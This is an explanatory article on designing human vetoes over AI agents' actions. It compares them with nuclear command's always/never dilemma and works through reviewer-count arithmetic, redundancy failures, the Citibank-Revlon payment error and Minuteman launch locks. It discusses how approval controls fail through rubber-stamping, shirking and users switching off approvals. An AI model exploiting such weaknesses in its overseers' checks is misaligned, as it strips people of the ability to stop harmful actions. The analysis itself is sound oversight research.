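# Human vetoes over AI actions and the always/never problem of nuclear command

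## The always/never problem and the forms a veto can take

A human veto over an AI system is a person's power to stop one of the system's actions from taking effect. Vetoes matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting on software, files or equipment as well as answering questions. An agent that can delete a file or send a payment can also delete the wrong file or pay the wrong person, so many companies have someone approve such steps first. That person may catch a mistake, but they may also approve it carelessly, or be asleep when the agent needs an answer and delay a useful action until it is too late.

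Designers of nuclear command systems have faced a similar conflict for more than seventy years. They want weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, but a measure that helps with one aim can hurt the other.

### Why the two aims collide

The political scientist Peter Feaver put this "always/never dilemma" at the heart of nuclear command and control in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), his prepared statement to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The "always" half follows from deterrence. A country that deters attack by threatening retaliation has to convince its adversaries that it could still retaliate after the worst attack they can devise. If they think a clever first strike would leave its arsenal unusable, they have a reason to launch one early in a crisis.

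The people and radio links that direct the weapons are easier to destroy than the weapons themselves. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, estimated that 1 to 5 percent of the American or Soviet arsenal at the time would have been enough to incapacitate the other side's command system. The president would also have little time to respond. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing where Feaver testified, Senator Benjamin Cardin said a missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). In that time, the president and advisers would have to identify the attack, assess it, decide and get an order out.

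The "never" half matters because a single unauthorized detonation would be a catastrophe in itself, and Feaver adds that it could set off an escalation that threatens civilization. American warheads therefore carry sensors that block detonation until the weapon has gone through the spin, gravity and altitude changes of an intended flight. Some also carry permissive action links, which are locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code.

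Designers of nuclear systems accept a much higher failure rate on the "always" side than on the "never" side. *Nuclear Surety*, a US Department of Defense handbook chapter, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident. On the "always" side, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes 2026) reports that US Strategic Command rates a radio link between airborne command posts and missile launch sites as fully satisfactory at 99 percent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 percent. That link is a backup, and connectivity is a different quantity from the chance of an explosion, so the gap between these figures does not show how much of one aim designers would give up for the other.

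Pre-delegation is Feaver's example of a measure that serves one aim at the other's expense. A president authorizes military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, describe how President Eisenhower did this in 1957, and how up to seven senior American commanders held such authority at some point between his administration and Gerald Ford's. An enemy then gains much less by killing the president, because the commanders can still act. But they can act only if they don't have to get an unlock code from someone else, who may be dead. Each commander must therefore hold everything needed to issue a valid order, and so could also issue an unauthorized one that looks valid to everyone further down the chain of command.

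Measures that serve the "never" requirement can also undermine the "always" requirement. Arceneaux notes in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) that tight political oversight of nuclear forces guards against unwanted use but slows the response and leaves the arsenal more exposed to a first strike.

This is only a tendency. Feaver credits earlier leaders with improvements that did not worsen the dilemma, and the reforms he likes best give a president more time to think, for instance through better missile defences, which helps on both sides of the dilemma. But he warns against gaining that time by making the arsenal unusable in a crisis, which could make nuclear war more likely. He thinks no single balance is optimal, because the right one changes with technology and politics.

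### Positive control, negative control and two ways to fail

Analysts use "negative control" for everything that prevents unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and "positive control" for the assurance that leaders can give an order and that forces will carry it out. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, ties positive control to the "always" side of Feaver's problem and negative control to the "never" side. Steinbruner remarks that "negative control" was an outsiders' label and not standard military usage, and the terms are still used inconsistently. The Department of Defense, for example, speaks of keeping weapons "under positive control" when it means something close to secure custody. Official definitions can also combine the two, as in the Department of Energy's *Use Control*, where "use control" covers whatever allows timely authorized use while precluding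 or delaying an unauthorized detonation.

Negative control dominates in peacetime, but Steinbruner argues that a military that kept those procedures unchanged deep into a crisis would invite defeat through the destruction of its central command. Narang argues that every nuclear state gives lower levels of command the ability to use its weapons at some point, though the timing differs between states. He expects China to do so very late in a war and Pakistan probably early in a crisis.

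When central command stops communicating or a part breaks, a weapon fails safe if it does not explode, and a force fails impotent if it cannot carry out a valid order. Feaver draws this distinction when he warns that design features which make the system "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe" could undermine deterrence. The two failures can look identical from outside, since nothing happens in either case, but they differ in whether action was needed.

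A "weaklink", as the Department of Defense describes it, is a warhead component that must work for the weapon to detonate, and engineers build it to fail early under extreme conditions such as a severe fire. If it fails in a burning aircraft, the weapon has failed safe, but if it fails on the way to an ordered target, the weapon has failed impotent. Narang adds a third possibility, a force that fails deadly, meaning that its holders can launch without any word from the centre.

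### The paradox of control

Locks and codes are only part of a control system. Feaver divides such a system into hardware (the devices), software (the rules and procedures for using them) and "wetware" (the people), and holds that software trumps hardware and wetware trumps software. Past reviews of American nuclear command found some faulty hardware, but more often they found problems with rules and people, including a pattern called the "paradox of control".

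Senior commanders who fear misuse may impose restrictions so cumbersome that subordinates can no longer do their jobs. The subordinates, who will be held responsible if the work isn't done, then find a workaround. Their superiors may not know about it, or may not fully understand it, and the system they run no longer behaves as it does on paper. Each further restriction strengthens the incentive to get round it, so a measure meant to serve the "never" side can end up weakening it.

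### Always and never for an AI agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent look after a database server. At two in the morning the disk is nearly full, and the agent proposes to delete all backups more than 30 days old. If the disk fills, the database stops accepting customers' orders. Old backups are usually worthless. But suppose the backup program broke five weeks ago and has written damaged files ever since, so the only good copy is among the old ones.

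An always failure occurs when a wanted action does not happen, or happens too late to be useful, as when the backups really are worthless but nobody lets the agent delete them and the shop goes down. A never failure occurs when an action happens that should not have, as when the agent deletes the one good copy and nobody notices until they need it. A reviewer can contribute to a never failure by letting a harmful deletion through (a false approval), or to an always failure by stopping a good one (a false block).

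A veto can only block actions. It cannot, for example, make an agent notice a full disk. It can therefore help only with the "never" side of the problem, and its delays and false blocks make the "always" side worse.

What enforces the veto also matters. Lewis and Tertrais, in *Pressing the Button* (2019), distinguish the legal authority to use nuclear weapons from the physical ability to use them. An agent with a written instruction to ask before deleting lacks the authority to delete on its own but is still able to. If the server rejects every delete command until a person confirms it, the agent lacks the ability as well.

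### Three forms of veto and their defaults

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the best-known engineering list of ways operators and machines can divide control, ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. On one level the computer acts if the human approves, on the next it gives the human a limited time to object, and on the one after that it acts and then informs the human. These correspond to three forms of veto, though the last does so only roughly. In practice, they differ in what the system does by default when the person says nothing or cannot be reached.

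Under **prior approval**, no action goes ahead until a person approves it. If the agent sends its request at two in the morning while the engineer is asleep, the backups stay in place. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing company agents, the system either terminates an action or holds it when a request goes unanswered, depending on the organization's settings. Holding the action has its own risk, because the facts behind the request may have changed by the time the engineer approves it in the morning.

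With a **timed veto**, the action goes ahead unless a person objects within a set time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends something similar for medium-risk actions, where the user is notified and has a brief window to cancel, 30 seconds in its example. The sleeping engineer couldn't respond that quickly. The window has to be long enough for a person to wake up, look and test whether the newer backups restore, but it has to end before the harm occurs. If the disk has 40 gigabytes free and loses 10 an hour, it fills in four hours, so a three-hour window with a loud alarm could work. If it fills in ten minutes, no window would work, because the engineer needs longer than that to wake up and test the backups.

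An **override** lets the system act on its own, but a person can stop it partway through. If no one does, the action is completed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in which the user is an "observer" who can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise get involved. Overrides suit slow actions. Deleting a file takes about a second, so an engineer who halts the agent after it deletes the sixth backup saves the seventh but cannot recover the first six. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says more generally that emergency switches and rollbacks may be useless against consequential, irreversible actions.

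Under prior approval, if the human doesn't answer, the agent keeps the old backup. This fails safe if the backup was precious and fails impotent if the disk fills. Under the other two forms, the agent acts even if it hears nothing from the human, as Narang's fail-deadly force would if it heard nothing from central command, though the agent's stakes are much smaller.

Choosing a default is easier if someone first makes the action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorizes it. The chief executive's approval doesn't make a deletion recoverable, but moving the old backups to cheap storage for a month keeps them recoverable and frees the disk just as well. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) builds on this by sorting actions by reversibility and impact. Fixed rules forbid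 some actions, such as deleting the newest backup known to restore, and allow harmless ones, so a person reviews only the rest. The aim is to avoid both irreversible damage and "approval fatigue", in which users click yes by reflex.

Feaver's paradox has a counterpart in the oversight of AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of its coding agent, Claude Code, switch off step-by-step approval more often than beginners do, though they also interrupt the agent more. They have moved from prior approval to override. That may be a sensible trade for someone working alone. But if a company's policy says that a person approves every deletion, an employee who switches off approval makes that statement false, and the manager who wrote the policy may never find out.

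### Where the comparison is weak

Some writers apply the nuclear lesson directly to AI. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) cites a false missile alarm of 1979 in arguing that people must keep the ability to say "no" to agents. The lesson may be right, but the two settings differ in ways that affect how burdensome a veto is and how well it works.

The plainest difference is frequency. The United States has prepared for nuclear war for decades and has not fought one since 1945, whereas a busy AI agent may act thousands of times a day. Most of those actions matter little. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic judged 0.8 percent irreversible. At that rate, if the system could identify the irreversible ones, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would need a person's approval for about eight of them.

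That condition is demanding. Anthropic had its own model classify each action in isolation. Deleting one of seven backups looks recoverable while the other six remain, but deleting all seven in a row may not be, and rating each action separately can miss this.

Feaver and Geers conclude that Feaver's always/never dilemma does not apply to cyber conflict in quite the same way, because attacks are constant and their effects often pass or can be reversed. Damage is often done before a commander can gather evidence, which is a reason to automate responses, but the lower stakes make the risks of pre-delegation harder to justify. They favour advance authority mainly for defensive steps, such as isolating malicious code on one's own network. A similar division could suit AI agents, which would be free to take local, reversible steps while humans kept a veto over the rest.

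The other large difference is that nuclear procedures mostly have people checking people. The Department of Defense's two-person rule requires at least two screened people wherever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorized step by the other. Both know the same task and work at the same pace. Even so, Lewis and Tertrais expect that military discipline would lead people to carry out a launch order in the vast majority of cases.

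The engineer with the full disk has no such partner. The software can produce requests faster than anyone can read them, about files the engineer may never have opened, and nobody has screened the engineer for the job. The engineer is likely to rubber-stamp the requests, approving them by habit without an examination that could lead to refusal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among its open questions. More reviewers and slower agents would help, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can be so burdensome that it undermines the reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

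## How the number of approvers changes the errors

A company that doesn't trust one engineer to check its agent's deletions can add a second. Whether this makes the system safer depends on how the company combines their answers. Requiring both engineers to say yes lets fewer bad deletions through but blocks more good ones, while letting the agent go ahead as soon as either says yes has the opposite effect.

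### Reviewers in series and in parallel

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how the number of approvers changes the errors organizations make when choosing investment projects. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz 1984), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, compares two arrangements. In a "hierarchy", a lower bureau screens every project and forwards the ones it approves to a higher bureau, so a project needs two approvals. In a "polyarchy", a project that one firm rejects can go to another firm, so one approval is enough. Sah and Stiglitz liken the hierarchy to electrical components wired in series and the polyarchy to components wired in parallel.

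As long as reviewers make some mistakes, a polyarchy, in which any one reviewer can approve a project, accepts more projects, both good and bad, than a system that requires every reviewer's consent. Requiring unanimous consent therefore leads to fewer false approvals but more false blocks.

The better arrangement depends on the reviewers and the stakes. If good and bad projects are equally common, and a bad one loses as much as a good one gains, the polyarchy earns more when a reviewer's chances of approving a good project and of approving a bad one add up to less than 100%. Strict reviewers reject many good projects, so giving projects a second chance helps. Requiring a second approval works better when reviewers are lenient and let too much through.

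In a later paper, Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the analysis to a committee of n members that accepts a project when at least k of them approve. Minuteman missile crews, for instance, launch by a vote of this kind. If each member approves a given kind of action with probability p, independently of the others, the committee approves it with probability

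P(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j = k, k + 1, …, n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick which j members say yes. If all must agree (k = n), the sum reduces to p^n. If one yes is enough (k = 1), it reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance that the members don't all refuse. If two of three must agree, the sum is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Suppose each reviewer approves 98% of good actions and 20% of harmful ones. The last column of the table uses 86.4% instead of 20%, a figure from research on coding agents' permission prompts.

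| Rule | Good actions passed | Harmful actions passed, if each reviewer passes 20% | Harmful actions passed, if each reviewer passes 86.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 98% | 20% | 86.4% |
| Both of two | 96.04% | 4% | 74.6% |
| Either of two | 99.96% | 36% | 98.2% |
| Two of three | 99.88% | 10.4% | 95.0% |

With the stricter reviewers, a rule that two of three must approve lets through more good actions than a single reviewer would, and only about half as many harmful ones. With the lax reviewers, the same rule lets through 95.0% of harmful actions, so the company would have been safer with one reviewer than with three.

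### Why the turning point is 50%

Imagine that Ana reviews alone, and the company then adds two colleagues who approve harmful actions at the same rate p as she does. A majority vote changes the outcome only when both colleagues disagree with her. She approves and both colleagues refuse with probability p(1 − p)². She refuses and both approve with probability (1 − p)p². The majority's approval rate therefore differs from Ana's by

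(1 − p)p² − p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Adding the two colleagues doesn't change the rate of false approvals when p, each reviewer's chance of approving a harmful action, is one half. It lowers the rate when p is smaller and raises it when p is larger, because a majority vote amplifies the tendency its members share. When p is 20%, the rate falls by 9.6 percentage points, and when p is 86.4%, it rises by 8.6. With five reviewers at 86.4%, a majority would approve 98.0% of harmful actions.

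The 50% figure applies to majority rule. Under Sah and Stiglitz's general condition, a committee's errors vanish as its size, n, grows if the required share of approvals, k/n, lies between the rate at which members approve bad projects and the rate at which they approve good ones. A two-thirds requirement meets this condition for strict reviewers, who approve 20% of bad projects and 98% of good ones, so a growing committee of them gets better. Lax reviewers approve 86.4% of bad projects and 98% of good ones, both above two thirds, so a growing committee of them ends up approving nearly everything.

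A stricter threshold reduces the lax reviewers' false approvals, but slowly. Requiring nine of ten to approve would pass 98.4% of good actions, but also 59.7% of harmful ones. If approval had to be unanimous, getting false approvals below 10% would take sixteen reviewers, who would block 28% of good actions.

Sah and Stiglitz treat perfect decisions as economically unattainable because nobody can hire unlimited reviewers. In *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, Sah (1991) adds that people also garble what they tell each other, so decisions might not be perfect even if reviewers cost nothing.

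The rules also differ in speed and workload. Simultaneous reviews cause the least delay, but every action then needs two. If both reviewers must approve and the second waits for the first, good actions still need 1.98 reviews on average, because the first reviewer approves nearly all of them, and the agent has to wait for one review after another. If either approval is enough and the second reviewer sees only what the first refused, the average falls to 1.02. Requiring both approvals therefore prevents never failures best but makes useful actions wait longest, unless the reviews are simultaneous.

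### When a veto pays

We can extend the example from counting errors to measuring the harm they cause. Suppose a share h of an agent's proposed actions is harmful, and each harmful action that goes ahead causes an average loss of H. If a reviewer catches a harmful action with probability v, reviewing prevents an average loss of h·v·H per proposed action.

Against this saving stand two costs. The remaining share, 1 − h, consists of good actions worth B each, and the reviewer wrongly blocks a fraction f of them, which loses (1 − h)·f·B. Every review also causes a delay that costs D, whatever the answer. A veto pays when

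h·v·H > (1 − h)·f·B + D

This follows from the profit formula in Sah and Stiglitz's 1988 paper if one compares a single reviewer with none and counts delay as the cost of evaluation. It assumes that a blocked good action is lost altogether. If the agent can ask again an hour later, B should be only the value lost in that hour.

Suppose one in a thousand of an agent's actions is harmful (h = 0.001), a reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of good actions (f = 0.02), each good action is worth $10, and the delay from each review costs $1. The right-hand side is 0.999 × 0.02 × $10 + $1, or about $1.20. If the reviewer passes 86.4% of harmful actions, v is 0.136 and the veto pays only if a harmful action costs more than about $8,800. If v is 0.89, a rate that also comes from research on permission prompts, the threshold falls to about $1,350.

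Delay accounts for $1.00 of the $1.20. If approvals took no time, the break-even harm would drop to about $1,470 for the weaker reviewer and $225 for the better one.

Choosing which actions to review matters even more. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer only a small group of suspicious actions, of which 5% are harmful. Even the weaker reviewer is then worth the delay if a harmful action costs at least about $175. Raising the share of harmful actions from 0.1% to 5% cuts this break-even cost fiftyfold, whereas replacing the weaker reviewer with the good one cuts it by a factor of six or seven. This holds only for actions that reach the reviewer, and harmful actions that the filter misses get no review.

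A second reviewer is harder to justify than the first. If the first catches 89% of harmful actions, only about one in 8,900 of the actions that reach the second is harmful, but the second review still delays all of them. Under the same assumptions, a second reviewer of equal quality pays for itself only if a harmful action costs more than about $12,000, compared with $1,350 for the first. For reviewers who catch 13.6%, that threshold rises only from $8,800 to about $10,000, because the first misses most of the harmful actions.

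The stakes also determine how many of an existing group should have to agree. Sah and Stiglitz prove that the best number of required approvals rises as bad projects become more common or more costly. Suppose three of the reviewers who pass 20% of harmful actions review every action whatever the rule, and the other values stay the same. Letting any one of them approve is best if a harmful action costs less than about $31. Requiring two approvals is best between about $31 and about $6,000, and requiring all three is best above that.

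H is hard to estimate because it averages many small losses and a few enormous ones. A company that has seen only the small losses will underestimate it.

### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that one reviewer's approval of a harmful action doesn't change the chance that the next reviewer will approve it. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) say in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that even machine parts rarely fail independently, because backups often face the same external loads. They add that a backup still generally lowers the chance of failure, but by less than it would if failures were independent.

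Extra approvers help much less when the same requests fool all of them. Suppose each reviewer still passes 20% of harmful actions, but three quarters of those false approvals come from requests that would fool anyone, perhaps because the agent's summary leaves out a crucial fact. Every reviewer passes these requests, which make up 15% of all harmful actions. Requiring two approvals then lets through 15.3% of harmful actions instead of 4%, and requiring ten still lets through 15%.

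In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. He was writing about the rush to put more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he describes three ways redundancy can backfire.

A backup can introduce a common cause of failure, one that disables the other components too. Sagan illustrates this with the number of engines on a jet, in an example reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy*. He assumes that 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for example by starting a fire.

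Suppose each engine on an aircraft fails on 1% of flights (an exaggerated figure), and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With one engine, it crashes on 1% of flights. With two, it crashes on about 0.8%, because the second engine usually saves the plane. With three, it crashes on 1.2%, because the third engine increases the risk of fire more than it reduces the risk of losing every engine. Boeing used an analysis of this kind when it gave the 777 two engines.

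The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is to let any one of several people approve its actions. Adding an approver makes it more likely that someone is available at night, but also more likely that an attacker steals one of the approvers' accounts.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) accepts that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor. But he points out that a larger force also has enough people to apply a two-person rule, or the three-person rule that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use. If three attackers faced five guards, one traitor among the guards could decide the fight, but one among twenty probably could not.

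**Shirking.** People may try less hard when they believe others will do the checking. Sagan illustrates this with a guard who is 75% effective alone and loses 15 percentage points with each colleague who joins. If any one effective guard can stop an attack, two guards are 84% effective together, three are 83% effective, and five are only 56% effective. With six guards, effectiveness falls to zero.

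Bunn objected that these numbers were invented and that the conclusion depended on them. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, the group's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, the group's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards. No public data showed which assumption was right, so Bunn recommended measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already staged.

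Experiments on monitoring machines do find shirking, though less extreme than that of Sagan's six idle guards. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people cross-checked an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the job with a partner, and expected only the team's result to count, made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. If two reviewers who would each catch 80% of harmful actions alone also caught 25% fewer when paired, each would catch 60%, and together they would catch 84% instead of 96%. The pair would then catch only four percentage points more than one reviewer working alone.

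People may also check less carefully when their partner is a machine. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) describes an experiment in which people inspected boards for defects, either alone or after a robot. On the five occasions the researchers compared, those working with the robot found 3.3 defects on average and those working alone found 4.2. The task lasted about 90 minutes in a laboratory where participants knew researchers were watching. One of the researchers told Robohub that she would expect a much greater loss of motivation on long, routine shifts with little feedback. When an agent tests its own work before asking for approval, its user may likewise take the test as a reason not to check the work.

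Reviewers who work in series can reasonably relax their standards somewhat. Sah and Stiglitz find that each should set a lower bar than reviewers in parallel would, because two strict screens would reject too many good projects. This works if the reviewers still examine what they pass. A reviewer who rubber-stamps proposals cannot tell good ones from harmful ones, so the second approval adds only delay.

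A backup may lead to **overcompensation**, in which people take bigger risks because they think it protects them. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in a joint of one of its boosters. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, worried that the cold would slow the first seal. Four senior managers at the company supported a postponement until a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. But the cold had stiffened both seals, so the backup had the same weakness as the first.

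Others dispute Sagan's reading of *Challenger*. Some blame pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blames rules and habits under which NASA had come to accept deviations as normal. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) also gives some reason to rank overcompensation below the other two mechanisms. It simulated a generic security system as it gained guards, and the results supported Sagan's hypotheses about common causes, which made the system backfire, and shirking, which made that effect worse.

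It can be hard to tell from outside why many reviewers missed the same error. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the problem slipped through partly because there were so many reviewers, each relying on the rest. But they could also have worked hard and all missed it for the same reason, such as a misleading drawing. The remedies differ, because making each reviewer personally accountable may reduce shirking but would not correct the drawing.

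### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It sent them nearly $900 million of its own money instead, although three people had approved the transaction. US District Judge Jesse Furman described how this happened in a February 2021 ruling. An appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022, as the law firm Choate (2022) recounts, but the appeal was about whether the lenders could keep the money and did not change Furman's account of the mistake.

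Citibank's loan software had no simple way to make the interest payment that Revlon wanted. Staff had to enter it as though Revlon were paying off the entire loan, and divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. Under the bank's instructions, this required changing three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The employee who entered the payment changed only the "principal" field.

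Citibank used what it called a "six-eye" procedure for such payments, in which one person entered the transaction, a second checked it and a third gave final approval. The first two worked in India for a contractor, Wipro, and the third was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three had to agree, which made this a three-out-of-three rule, the strictest available. But all three wrongly believed that changing the "principal" field was enough, so when the checker and the manager saw the wash account in that field, they concluded that the principal would stay inside the bank.

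The three approvers shared a single misunderstanding, so the chance that all three would err was close to the chance that one would. A fourth person with the same belief would also have approved. If each of the three had independently misread such a screen one time in a hundred, all three would have misread it one time in a million. Shirking doesn't explain the failure well, because the manager did check where the principal was going and got the answer wrong.

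The software also displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue, but didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, a correct payment would have produced the same warning, and clicking through it was normal.

Someone who compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have had a better chance of catching the error. The payment was more than a hundred times too large, and seeing that didn't require knowing what the three fields did. Software could make the same comparison. Jane Fraser, Citi's chief executive, called the episode a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*.

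Staff noticed the mistake the next day, when they reviewed the payments sent. Some lenders agreed to return about $385 million. Others refused to return their payments, which totaled more than $500 million, and Citibank did not settle with the last of them until December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

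## How Minuteman missiles were locked and launched by vote

Citibank relied on three people to refuse a bad payment, and all three approved it. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy wanted a safeguard for American nuclear weapons in Europe that would hold even if the people guarding them were willing to use them. His *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated June 6, ordered permissive action links for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them.

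### What the locks could and could not do

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo listing four things such a lock might achieve, from easiest to hardest. It could stop a single deranged individual, satisfy the legal and political requirement that the United States control its weapons, keep American or allied troops from firing without authority in a crisis or battle, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably be decisive against the deranged individual and would deter the troops. Ensuring that captors could never use a seized weapon was harder, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when they tampered with it, and nobody had finished developing a way to do that.

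The main device was an electromechanical lock that kept a bomb or warhead inoperable until it received a preset number. Some older bombs would get a plain combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Wiesner estimated that the work would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

A lock could also stop a legitimate launch. A hastily developed device might break, though Wiesner reported general agreement that this one was too simple to make the weapons less reliable. He conceded that the weapons would not work if the number never arrived from higher headquarters, but argued that any headquarters able to send an order to fire could send the number too. If circumstances demanded, he added, it could also release the number beforehand to the American custodian in the field. The weapon would then be as ready, and as loosely controlled, as it had been without a lock, so how far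 a lock favored "never" over "always" depended on who held the number.

Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's long-range bombers and land-based missiles, leaned towards "always". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of nuclear command, said SAC worried less about unauthorized launches than about being able to launch quickly when ordered, according to IFLScience's *Your Password May Be Stronger Than US Nuclear Codes*.

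### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegation, the opposite remedy to a lock, authorizes commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Kennedy inherited Eisenhower's letters granting this authority, and his national security team thought they were likely to lead to an unauthorized launch. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) reports that Kennedy neither revoked the letters nor issued new ones, because he feared that contradicting Eisenhower, a revered general, would hurt his standing with the military. General Thomas Power, who ran SAC during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, believed he could order a nuclear strike if he lost contact with the president. Four months after ordering locks for Europe, Kennedy had still not settled whether SAC's commander needed his permission.

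Feaver and Geers point out that delegation costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive every conceivable attack would be unaffordable. Delegation also leaves legal authority with the president, who can take back control when communications return, although Feaver and Geers doubt this would go smoothly in a fast-moving crisis.

The weakness is that someone has to write the instructions before knowing what will happen. A 1960s plan called Furtherance provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it to let commanders respond against one country alone and answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. By 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the delegations. It is not publicly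 known whether any remain.

### A missile designed to launch fifty at a time

Kennedy's order of June 1962 covered Europe but not the Minuteman missiles that SAC began deploying in silos in the American Midwest and West later that year. A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles in unattended silos and five underground launch control centres, each with a two-officer crew. Each centre is responsible for ten missiles, but buried cables carry its launch commands to all 50.

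The Air Force had asked a committee under the engineer James Fletcher to examine the system before it went into service. In its *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), the committee rated the protection against an accidental launch of a single missile as unsatisfactory. The designers had calculated very small odds of such a launch, but the committee replied that it was far more likely that the designers had overlooked the worst way the system could fail, so the calculated odds meant very little.

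The committee was most uncertain about the crews. Launch officers were professionals in a post where "the well done job is doing nothing", and nobody knew how they would behave after months underground. The committee also doubted that officers' lapses would be independent of each other, since people in similar surroundings tend to act alike, and it noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. SAC already required two people for almost any operation with nuclear weapons, but the committee thought two might be too few when one command could launch 50 missiles. It also proposed a wall between the two officers during a launch, so that neither could coerce the other.

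The most thorough safeguard the committee considered was to station officers beside every silo to keep the ignition circuit broken until an order came. The Air Force's missile development office estimated that this would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. The committee settled for a switch at each silo that the launch centre would control by sending a constant tone down a cable. The missile could not launch while the tone continued.

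If the tone stopped, the switch would close and enable the missile. The engineers chose this "fail-enabled" design because, with the opposite default, a single explosion that cut the cables around one centre would have disabled ten missiles. A cut cable would not launch a missile by itself, since the missile still needed launch commands, but it would remove the new safeguard in the confusion of an attack. The report also acknowledged the "unsafety" of an oversafe system.

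### The dispute over eight zeros

Minuteman crews did eventually get a separate enabling step. A panel in each launch centre had a switch that made the missiles ready to accept a launch command and, beside it, eight numbered dials for a code. In a Princeton memo, Blair (2015) says that before 1977 the dials had to be set to 00000000 when the crew turned the switch, and that every crew knew this. If so, the code did not prevent a crew in the launch centre from enabling the missiles.

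After the press reported Blair's claim in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Air Force answered that "a code consisting of eight zeroes has never been used" to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair's memo cites the Air Force's own documents in response. The June 1973 revision of the Minuteman manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting of the dials and includes a picture of them set that way. Its launch checklist includes turning the switch to "enable" but has no step for dialling in a code. The March 1978 manual has a different panel, normally set to P7P7P7P7P7P7, and its checklist adds a step in which a crew member enters an unlock code before turning the switch. SAC's official history for 1977 describes a change made between the two manuals as ending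 the launch centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code".

The Air Force's wording may still be literally true. According to the 1973 manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available for transmission to the missiles. That code may have been stored in the equipment, and the zeros may have been only the dial setting that released it. If so, the missiles never received eight zeros, even though that was all the crews had to dial.

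SAC's history supports Blair on the question that matters more for safety. Until 1977, a launch centre contained everything its crew needed to enable the missiles. Blair complains that the Air Force told Congress that crews needed a code from outside during the 1970s, but didn't mention that this requirement began only in 1977.

### Why the code left the launch centre

The 1977 change was part of a programme called Rivet Save, which began as an attempt to save money on crews. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* describes the earlier schedule at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota, where officers worked tours of 36 to 40 hours, alternating shifts underground with rest periods upstairs. One of them, Craig Manson, remembered driving up to three hours home after a night shift. In July 1977 a single 24-hour shift underground replaced these tours, and one officer could sleep while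 the other kept watch.

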